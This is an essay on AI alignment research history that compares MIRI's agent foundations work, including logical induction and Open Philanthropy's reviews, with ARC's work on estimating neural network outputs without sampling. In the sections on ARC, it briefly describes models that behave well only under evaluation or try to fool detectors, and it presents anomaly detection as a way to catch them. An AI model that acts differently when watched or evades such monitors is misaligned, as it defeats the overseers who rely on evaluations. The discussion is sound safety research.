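Safeguarded AI's researchers had much more formal training than MIRI's by any reasonable count. MIRI's staff never included an established professor, and only three of its 35 workshop participants in 2013 had faculty posts. If a shortage of academic training held MIRI back, ARIA's projects should have had a clear advantage, provided that the problems ARIA set were as relevant to alignment as MIRI's.

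The difference between ARC and MIRI is one of degree. A larger share of ARC's researchers seem to have doctorates, and their fields are closer to machine learning, but half of MIRI's six researchers at the end of 2015 had doctorates in mathematics. ARC has five researchers now. Since the numbers differ little, the claim that talent was the bottleneck would have to rest on how good the individual researchers were, or on how well their training fitted the problems.

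Raw ability is harder to compare than credentials. MIRI had help from talented mathematicians, including an Olympiad contestant with a perfect score, two-time Putnam honourees and, through its workshops, young mathematicians from Harvard and Princeton. Few of them worked on its problems for long, which matters if difficult theory requires years of concentration.

Yudkowsky, Kosoy and Dalrymple set the direction of their programmes without doctorates, while Christiano, who set ARC's, has one. If ARC turns out to have chosen better problems than the others, his training might be part of the reason, but so might his years of watching MIRI's approach closely.

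## What did MIRI's theorists produce, and how did outside experts judge it?

In 2016 the team MIRI had assembled the year before produced a result that MIRI thought more impressive than its older work. One outside expert later reviewed it very favourably, but Open Philanthropy's advisers mostly doubted that MIRI's theory would do much to make AI systems safer.

*MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, an appeal to donors, describes three kinds of alignment research: making AI systems stable and robust, giving them better approximations of human values, and limiting the harm when either effort falls short. Agent foundations dealt mainly with robustness. MIRI wanted a design for an agent that would pursue its objectives reliably even in situations its programmers had not foreseen. According to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, this challenge offered the most questions that researchers could already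 work on. MIRI also argued that this foundational work would make aligned systems easier to build later, so Wentworth's complaint about looking for lost keys under the streetlight may apply only in part.

### Logical induction

Someone can know exactly how to compute the digits of π and still not know whether the 87,653rd digit is a 7. A probability of about 10% seems reasonable, but Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction* that ordinary probability theory doesn't allow it. The theory requires that whenever A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. In effect, the theory describes a reasoner who has already worked out every logical consequence of what they know. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by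 1950.

MIRI cared about the problem because an AI system will often have to predict what a program, including its own code, will do without having time to run it. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) wrote that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic anyway because it is mathematicians' main tool for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7".

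Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ that day. A slow process of deduction adds to a list of proven theorems. On day n, for instance, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

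A trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. Its computing time on day n may grow only as fast as some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, which rules out strategies that need exponentially more time. If it buys Tᵢ(φ) shares of φ on day i, with a negative number for a sale, its net worth by day n is

worthₙ(W) = Σ Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)),

where the sum runs over all statements and all days up to n. W is an assignment of truth values, with W(φ) equal to 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Many assignments remain possible on any given day, because most statements are still unproven.

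On each day, a trader has a possible net worth for every way of assigning true or false to sentences that fits the theorems proven so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these possible net worths, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader can exploit the market.

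A simple case shows how the criterion keeps prices consistent with logic. The statements φ and "not not φ" are true in the same circumstances. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50. A trader can buy a tenth of a share of φ and sell a tenth of a share of "not not φ". The payouts cancel whether φ is true or false, and the trader keeps one cent. In general, a trader who trades δ shares when the price gap is δ dollars earns δ² dollars. If the gap stayed at ten cents forever, the trader could repeat the trade and profit without limit, which the criterion forbids. In a logical inductor, the gap must therefore shrink to zero.

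The criterion also makes the reasoner learn from statistical patterns. Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for all large n. A trader could sell these shares for 30 cents and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. It could keep its risk within a fixed budget by waiting for proofs to settle its old bets before it placed many new ones. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents, unless an efficient method can predict the digits better, in which case traders using it would profit until prices reflected its predictions.

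The scheme could have failed on statements that refer to their own prices, such as one that is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents this statement pays $1, so traders should buy it, and at 50 cents it pays nothing, so they should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the price. Orders that change gradually from buying to selling must pass through zero, so at some price the trader does neither. The statement's price then settles close to 50 cents.

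Their algorithm for computing the prices uses the same fact. It combines the possible traders into one large trader, adding more each day, and finds prices at which the large trader has no profitable trade. This proves that logical inductors exist and that a computer could, in principle, run one.

The market is based on a weaker version of a classic argument in probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that people who break them can fall for a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it. But a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than you do can also take your money, so only a reasoner who knew every theorem would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the reasoner be protected against bookmakers with limited computing time.

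*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that researchers have wanted from a method of reasoning about unproven mathematics. MIRI's researchers designed their algorithm to have only two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that versions of ten others follow. For example, a logical inductor develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the result, also emphasises that logical inductors trust their own reasoning process. MIRI wanted this property because an AI system that designs its successor has to judge whether to trust the successor's reasoning.

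Of the other five properties, one is provably incompatible with two that the algorithm has, and it is unclear whether the algorithm has another two of the five. It lacks the remaining two, which matter most in practice: efficiency and the ability to decide which questions are worth thinking about.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Most of its good properties hold only in the long run, and the researchers could prove only poor bounds on how long that takes. The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about what the reasoner believes on any particular day. If someone replaced the prices on the first billion days with nonsense, the result would still count as a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a finite number of days.

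Three of the paper's five authors (Garrabrant, Critch and Taylor) were among the researchers MIRI hired in 2015. MIRI's spending rose only modestly, from $1.65 million in 2015 to a projected $1.8–2 million in 2016. Output improved after these stronger researchers joined, as we would expect if talent was the bottleneck. This is fairly good evidence that MIRI had previously been short of trained mathematicians, though it doesn't show that theorems of this kind would lead to safer AI.

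### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

Open Philanthropy had trouble assessing MIRI's research, so in 2016 it commissioned an unusually thorough review before deciding on a grant. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether the next person MIRI hired would contribute much. The review therefore tested something close to the claim that talent was the bottleneck, although it could only cover the kind of recruits MIRI was already attracting.

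Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. Two advisers and one or two external reviewers read each of the four written papers. No external reviewer saw the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, assessed it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make AI safer.

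The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that all of it together was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in the same time.

That is a poor result for several researchers' work, even allowing for the other things they did. But the comparison with an intelligent student suggests that the advisers didn't think raw ability was the main thing missing. One external reviewer made a similar point after reading "Inductive Coherence", a paper by Garrabrant and others on giving related mathematical statements consistent probabilities. The reviewer called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" without "real computer science sensibilities", but warned that this judgement came from a quick look at two or three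 of their other papers. An experienced computer scientist could have supplied both the supervision and the sensibilities. If experience counts as talent, MIRI lacked talent, but hiring more bright people with new doctorates wouldn't have fixed that.

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was the exception to the lukewarm verdict. HOL is a formal logic in which computers can check proofs. The paper is about a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version should be able to do the same for its own successor, and so on. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a consistent logical system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, and so can't be used to fully verify a successor that uses the same logic.

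Fallenstein and Kumar avoid this problem by giving each version slightly stronger assumptions than the next. The assumptions concern inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove they exist. If a successor proves a statement by assuming that n of these sets exist, one inside another, the current program can accept the statement as true by assuming n + 1. A program that assumes ten can therefore approve a successor that assumes nine, which can approve one that assumes eight, and so on until none are left. Fallenstein and Kumar also wrote software that produces the necessary proofs automatically.

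In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an external reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. It required both deep knowledge of logic and skill at building software. Specialised training such as Kumar's therefore probably did produce better work in this case. The reviewer also noted that the authors hadn't tried their method on an actual program that updates itself. Kumar was leading a follow-up project, but Soares reported that unpolished parts of HOL were slowing it down.

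Both internal reviewers of the same paper doubted that AI systems would ever face the problem it solved. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less promising than typical safety research, because they expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than proving theorems. The other rated it about as promising as most safety proposals. So the paper that needed the rarest skills did best on technical quality but no better than average on relevance. This is what one would expect if MIRI's approach had little to do with deep learning, because developers would then be unable to use the theorems, even if better theorists improved them.

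The advisers also generally didn't think that solving the problems in the agenda as a whole would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning is now behind all the leading AI systems, so this objection is stronger than it was in 2016. However, Open Philanthropy called its judgement on relevance particularly tentative, and some advisers thought that versions of the agenda could be valuable if MIRI pursued them effectively. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic of the four.

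Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Soares had told Open Philanthropy that $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, so he evidently expected to find that many suitable people if he had the money. Open Philanthropy gave the smaller amount because it doubted the value of the research, not because it thought MIRI would struggle to recruit.

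### MIRI's reply and the 2017 grant

MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable on the whole. But it argued that the reviewers had underestimated two of the papers, "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", because these had led directly to logical induction.

Soares agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling alone. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relations, so two statements that can't both be true get probabilities that add up to no more than 1. The method in "Asymptotic Convergence" learns from patterns, such as the frequencies of the digits of π. The simplest ways of doing these two things conflicted, and the attempt to combine them produced logical induction. This account is plausible, since logical induction's market does both. It also suggests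 that reviewing theory paper by paper can miss the value of a result that matters mainly for what it leads to.

Soares also agreed with one reviewer that "Inductive Coherence" lacked natural examples in which its method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. The same reviewer objected that algorithms which search through all possible proofs take exponential time. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. No computer could carry out the best existing theories of ideal reasoning, so he considered any algorithm that a computer could run, however slowly, to be progress.

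He traced most of the disagreement to two of his beliefs. He thought that aligning smarter-than-human AI would be very hard unless its designers understood in principle how it reasoned. He also thought that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI came first more easily than the advisers supposed. Events have so far gone against the second belief, since MIRI's alternatives have not displaced deep learning as the dominant approach to AI.

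Soares also defended MIRI's choice of problems. He hoped that some deep problems weren't especially hard and only looked hard because the usual methods didn't suit them. He said MIRI's most interesting discoveries came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". If he was right, an unusual point of view would matter more than exceptional technical skill, and MIRI could make progress without hiring the strongest mathematicians.

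Before the reviews came in, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. MIRI wasn't very confident in this prediction, which proved mostly right. If it was right for the reason MIRI gave, the poor reviews are only weak evidence against the research. But MIRI also had to explain why its papers couldn't convince seven computer science professors. It conceded that its explanations might have been weak.

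A more favourable expert opinion soon followed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's expected budget. It said this was partly because it had received a very positive review of logical induction from an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach.

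The new review shows that a strong researcher outside MIRI could appreciate its best result once there was a paper to read. But this was one opinion, and most of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers remained unconvinced. Open Philanthropy itself claimed only that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable.

### Why MIRI gave up theory

In 2017, the year it received the large grant, MIRI began engineering-heavy research that soon became its largest focus. Soares described the aim as new, practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. MIRI also wanted to identify parts of thinking that could be transparent to an observer.

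In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the 2017 project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) told supporters that the new research had made less concrete progress than expected. This verdict did not cover agent foundations, but the project's failure helps test the talent claim because MIRI had far more money by then. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, over four times as much as in 2015.

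Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. He also thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon smarter-than-human AI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. He didn't list a lack of talent separately. Poor execution could include it, but MIRI expressed confidence in its "strong pool of talent" in the same update. Organisations rarely say publicly that their staff aren't good enough, so neither the omission nor the praise is strong evidence that MIRI had enough talent.

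MIRI reported that its theorists' progress was often "bottlenecked on our using the wrong lenses for thinking about problems", or on the lack of a simple way to state an intuition mathematically and test it. Its researchers were therefore especially interested in new frameworks, and the update picked out two, Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames.

A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is something an agent could do, each column is something its environment could do, and each entry is the world that results. The standard model of an agent assumes a fixed boundary between agent and environment, with inputs and outputs crossing it. Garrabrant's model lets researchers draw the boundary in different places and ask, for example, when one agent is part of another. This is work on how to pose problems, represented by P in the models of research output.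 A more talented researcher might have invented such frameworks sooner, so MIRI's statement doesn't rule out talent as the deeper cause.

Keeping research private may have made matters worse. Demski thought that secrecy slowed research significantly by removing the feedback that public work receives, though some of his colleagues disagreed. He also wrote that the main obstacle to progress in AI safety was still confusion about basic concepts, such as human values. Neither complaint is about the ability of MIRI's staff. However, MIRI reported in 2020 that some researchers were leaving because it was changing direction, away from the work that suited them best.

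By early 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments first halted progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Most of its researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that AI with general human-level abilities would arrive in nine years. A programme that needed several decades made little sense on that timetable. MIRI closed the agent foundations team later in 2024.

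Time was therefore the reason MIRI gave most consistently. It cited slow progress in 2020 and a lack of time in 2024. Better researchers might have helped, but MIRI never said that it had looked for them at this stage and failed to find them. Recruitment could not have met Yudkowsky and Soares's wish for smarter people.

### Progress by the three measures

MIRI's record of winning experts' respect is mixed but better than the 2016 verdict suggests. Fallenstein and Kumar published their paper at a specialist conference on theorem proving, and its external reviewer thought highly of it. Logical induction impressed at least one leading machine learning researcher. The *Journal of Applied Logics* published a revised version of Kosoy's paper on approximate reasoning, and *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted one on decision theory by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. This output is respectable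 for a small team but modest for a programme that ran for more than ten years. Outsiders cannot judge much of MIRI's work because it later became secretive.

MIRI made limited progress towards its own goals. Logical induction gave a good partial answer to one question on the agenda, how to reason about mathematics with limited time, but left efficiency and decision-making unsolved. Löb's theorem concerns what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. Critch proved a version for reasoners with limited resources, which shows how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate without leaving themselves open to exploitation. Both results are pieces of a theory of ideal agents, but MIRI never combined them into a design for such an agent. In 2024 its leaders judged that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what alignment required.

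No developer is known to have trained, tested or deployed an AI model differently because of a theorem from agent foundations. MIRI did influence the people who work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy credited it with explaining the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001 and with inspiring other researchers. But Yudkowsky wrote those early explanations long before the theory programme, without a team of mathematicians. MIRI had no clear way to get its theorems to the companies that build AI. Demski recalled that people at MIRI assumed a good enough result would lead to something, but he never knew what.

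## How far has the Alignment Research Center's theory work got?

ARC's researchers study neural networks, which AI companies build, so those companies could apply ARC's results more directly than MIRI's theorems. The researchers have found that for some networks, they can predict average behaviour from the weights using less compute than running the network on many inputs. But these networks are untrained and have random weights.

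### Three goals since 2021

ARC's first goal was eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what is in its internal picture of the world. Its researchers proposed methods on paper, looked for a plausible story in which each would eventually fail, and dropped any method for which they found one. ARC said this let it consider many ideas quickly but risked missing methods that would work because of some feature of real models. The feedback was also limited, because a story of failure shows little about how close a method came to working.

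In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which asks whether there is a general way to estimate a quantity by deduction when nobody can prove its exact value. Mathematicians often do this informally by presuming that two things are independent until they see a reason to think otherwise. For example, a circuit might output 1 only if bits A and B are both 1 and bits B and C are both 1. With random bits, each condition holds a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives a 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs 1. The true chance is 1/8, because B appears in both pairs and only three bits have to be 1. Pointing out the shared bit gives a reason to correct the estimate.

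ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument, and hoped to use it to elicit latent knowledge. In the bank example, researchers would first explain why the model's predicted footage normally looks fine. If a burglar had tampered with the camera, the footage would still look fine, but the usual explanation would no longer apply, so a program could raise an alarm. ARC calls this method mechanistic anomaly detection.

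ARC had heuristic arguments to study but no standard for judging whether an estimate was good enough. It next tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models. ARC's methods that used the model's internals beat plain random sampling, but importance sampling, which picks inputs likely to produce the rare output, worked best. Jacob Hilton says in the talk *Low probability estimation* that the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

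In 2025, ARC adopted its present goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, Neyman wrote that ARC was making progress faster than at any time since he first joined as an intern in 2022, and that most of this came from the new goal. He thought the goal's main advantages were that researchers could check by experiment or proof whether they had met it, and that it had a clear use.

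This account comes from an insider, in a post that also invited job applications, but it has some support beyond enthusiasm. ARC had described cumulant propagation, the basic algorithm behind its best result, in the 2022 paper. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the details that make the algorithm accurate were new, and that the team found them only because it had set out to beat sampling.

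### Why compete with sampling?

Neyman starts from a simple plan for making a model safe. A developer builds a detector, perhaps out of existing language models, that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. The developer then searches for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe and trains the model to make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. To do this, the developer needs to know how likely a catastrophe is on each kind of input.

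Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of a very rare catastrophic output. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each of which holds one time in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and a developer would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC's plan also needs a detector that the model can't fool. ARC intends to use anomaly detection for this, but has not yet worked it out.

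Calculation can also replace sampling in a much simpler case. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let z be a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let φ be the height of that curve. The mean of ReLU(z) is

∫₀^∞ z φ(z) dz = φ(0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

One could estimate the mean of ReLU(z) by sampling values of z and averaging ReLU(z) over them. The mean of ReLU(z)² is 1/2, so the variance of ReLU(z) is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341 and its standard deviation is about 0.584. With 100 samples the standard error is 0.584/√100 ≈ 0.058, so the estimate would typically fall between 0.34 and 0.46. Reducing the error to 0.006 takes 10,000 samples, whereas one line of calculus gives the exact answer. ARC wants to replace sampling with similar calculations for whole networks,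 where an exact calculation is usually impossible but a good approximation may be possible.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such an approximation always exists. Let M be a network with weights θ. It takes a context c, which fixes the question, and a random input x. An estimator G receives θ, c, a tolerance ε and an explanation π, which describes the network's structure and may be at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. The conjecture is that for every architecture there is an estimator, and for every θ an explanation, such that for every ε

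time taken by G ≤ constant × (time to run M once) / ε²

and

average of (G's estimate − true mean)² ≤ ε² × average variance of M's output,

where the averages are over random contexts. These are the cost and the error of running 1/ε² random inputs through the network. With ε = 0.1, for instance, G has about as much time as 100 runs would take and must be at least as accurate.

The context is included because, without it, π could simply contain the answer. An explanation that has to help with many randomly chosen questions can't list all the answers, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

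G must also be mechanistic, which is the requirement that ARC can't define precisely. A mechanistic estimator never assumes that cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1 for each of 2²⁰ possible inputs (about a million), and a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0. G then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1, but G may only correct the crude estimate for the 100 inputs it has checked, which gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network does output 1 for every input, G can reach the right estimate only if π contains the reason.

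ARC discounts good evidence from samples, perverse as that seems, because samples can't expose a model that behaves well only under evaluation. An estimator that requires a reason for good behaviour should be harder for such a model to fool.

The principle is limited to matching sampling because some facts have no explanation. Suppose a circuit's output depends on only ten of its input bits, and the outputs for their 1,024 combinations are as good as random. An explanation can identify those ten bits, but G then has to try the combinations. If it has time for 512 of them, it does slightly better than sampling. Neyman expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

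An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a stronger version of the conjecture, in which a second program monitors the network's training and builds up π along the way, taking about as long as the training itself. This would roughly double the developer's training costs. Neyman calls that a small price for avoiding catastrophe, but a company in a close race might disagree.

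### Why there should be an explanation at all

ARC's confidence rests on the idea that if a mathematical object behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is a reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, the presumption of independence suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. If there were only finitely many, the principle implies that some structural fact about primes would explain why.

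Applied to networks, the principle explains why a mechanistic estimator should be able to match sampling. Suppose a crude analysis predicts that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. If the gap is too large to be chance, something in the circuit causes it, and an explanation can identify the cause.

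Past successes in mathematics support the principle but don't prove it, and they may be a biased sample because mathematicians may choose to study phenomena that look explicable. ARC's conjecture is also much stronger than the principle, because it requires explanations to be short and usable with little computation. It implies, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the two programs' strategies, using no more computation than having them play.

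Cryptography shows that an explanation can exist and still be infeasible to find. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. In ARC's June 2026 post, Winer gives this as the reason for watching training, when the structure is visible before anything can hide it. So ARC's methods would probably need a developer's cooperation from the start of training.

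### Propagating cumulants through a network

ARC has had its main success with the multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a grid of weights, then applies a function such as ReLU to each result. The network's width is n, and its depth is the number of hidden layers. The task is to use a particular network's weights to find its average output over random inputs drawn from the bell curve.

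Cumulant propagation carries statistical summaries of the numbers, called cumulants, through the network instead of the numbers themselves. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, which measure how much each number varies and how much pairs vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order describe how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to some order K and drops the rest.

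With K = 2, the algorithm handles each layer in two steps. If the numbers entering a layer have means μ and covariances Σ, multiplying them by the weights W gives exactly means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. For the ReLU step, the algorithm treats the numbers as if they came from a bell curve with those means and covariances, then finds each new mean and variance with an integral like the one above. It uses a simple approximation for the covariances. For example, if two numbers have mean 0 and a small covariance, ReLU reduces the covariance to about a quarter of its size.

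A tiny network shows where errors come from. It applies ReLU to each of two independent standard normal inputs, subtracts one result from the other and applies ReLU again. Each of the first two results has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If that difference followed a bell curve, the mean after the final ReLU would be √0.682 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329. The exact mean is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282, so the estimate is about 17% too high. The bell curve is wrong here because the difference is exactly zero whenever both inputs are negative.

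If there are 256 numbers instead of two, half of them added and half subtracted, and the total is scaled to the same variance, the error of the same method falls to well under 1%. This is because a sum of many independent numbers is close to a bell curve, which is also why cumulant propagation works best on wide networks.

In deeper networks, numbers in later layers are no longer independent, because they depend on the same inputs, and small errors build up. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) found, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, that the covariance of two different numbers shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single number doesn't, so a rough approximation is good enough for covariances but not for variances. They therefore treat cumulants in which the same number appears more than once separately and more accurately,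 and when K is odd they keep one extra total of the next order. When they removed these two adjustments, the algorithm's error stopped falling as networks got wider, and it could no longer compete with sampling. The researchers found the adjustments by analysing the errors mathematically, so theoretical skill clearly mattered here, although an engineer might eventually have found them by trial and error.

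### What the algorithm achieves

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth with random weights, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of n. To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². This result holds when the target error is small enough that sampling needs roughly n² samples or more. The comparison ignores constant factors, and the algorithm's constants get worse with depth. The proof covers only networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU, though they believe they could extend it.

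They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks up to 256 wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers. They ran about 17 billion samples through each network to learn the true averages. At width 256 with two hidden layers, their best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four hidden layers they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight hidden layers, those versions did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Sampling with evenly spread inputs was only one to ten times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

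Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. Their measurements roughly agree. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by eight, unless the width doubled too. The error from sampling doesn't grow with depth. ARC's researchers think a better algorithm could also avoid this growth, but they haven't found one.

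The efficiency figures count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and they exclude operations that the current program repeats but a better one could skip. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling. This matters little for a theoretical result, but the program is not yet a practical way to save money.

Rare events are the most relevant test for safety. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an outsider's introduction, uses a combination lock to show why their probabilities are hard to estimate. If only one combination opens the lock, a guess that the chance of opening it is zero is almost exactly right, but making it requires no knowledge of the lock. So an estimate of a rare event's probability is useful only if its error is small compared with the probability itself. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of their four-layer networks so that the average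 output became the probability of an unusually large value. Random sampling with 5,695 samples is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. With a similar amount of computation, cumulant propagation came within 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer.

They also used this method to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. The training reduced a calculated estimate of the small network's error and used no examples. The networks were only 8 and 16 wide, and ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

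The method has a long history outside ARC. Geoffrey Hinton and Brendan Frey published formulas for the mean and variance of ReLU outputs in 1999. In 2022, Kirsten Fischer and colleagues described a very similar approach in a physics journal, concentrating on K = 2, and used it to train small models to recognise handwritten digits. ARC extended the method to any order and proved how accurate it is on wide random networks. As with logical induction, outsiders can build on this work without sharing the researchers' views about AI risk, but far more outsiders already work on problems related to ARC's method.

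ARC has also matched sampling on other random problems. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers three of them. The first is to find how often a random point lies on the right side of every plane in a set of random planes. The second is to find how many true/false assignments satisfy a random logical formula. The third concerns the permanent, a quantity that is hard to compute for large grids of numbers. These results suggest that the approach isn't limited to one kind of object, though all of them are about random instances.

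### What is still missing

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction, which starts with a simple case and then shows how to get from each case to the next. The starting case is a network with random weights, as every network has before training, and the 2026 paper covers part of it. The next step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

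Cumulant propagation fails on trained networks because training can create the patterns that the method ignores. If two coin tosses are each scored as +1 for heads or −1 for tails, and a third number is the product of the two scores, then any two of the three numbers are independent. All their covariances are therefore zero, so a method with K = 2 would treat them as unrelated, even though any two determine the third. Keeping third-order cumulants would reveal this, but a network could learn a similar rule that involves ten numbers or fifty. A layer of width 256 has about 17 million third-order combinations and over 4 billion fourth-order ones. No algorithm can keep them all, so an explanation would have to indicate which ones matter.

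ARC has made a start by studying networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final weights. It has a way to write down the necessary explanation, but in 2025 it was still looking for an efficient way to turn that explanation into an estimate. Winer acknowledges in his overview that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He adds that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

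Christiano wrote in a discussion under *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He said it would be a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. One of these models has only 432 parameters. A commenter replied that he had already calculated the accuracy of several AlgZoo models exactly from their weights. His code is private, so the claim is hard to assess.

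Another gap is that ARC's theorems assume inputs from a known distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions people ask a chatbot. Winer suggests learning the distribution from examples and then calculating how the network behaves on it. He argues that a developer can safely learn about the world from samples because the world hasn't been optimised to deceive anyone, whereas a model may have been.

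The ReLU example shows that this can help a little. Suppose we know that z follows a bell curve with variance 1 but not that its mean is 0. From 100 samples we can estimate the mean to within about 0.1. ReLU's average output changes half as fast as the mean of z, so calculating the average output from the estimated mean gives a standard error of about 0.05, compared with 0.058 for averaging the 100 outputs directly. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on such problems, though it now has specific technical questions to work on.

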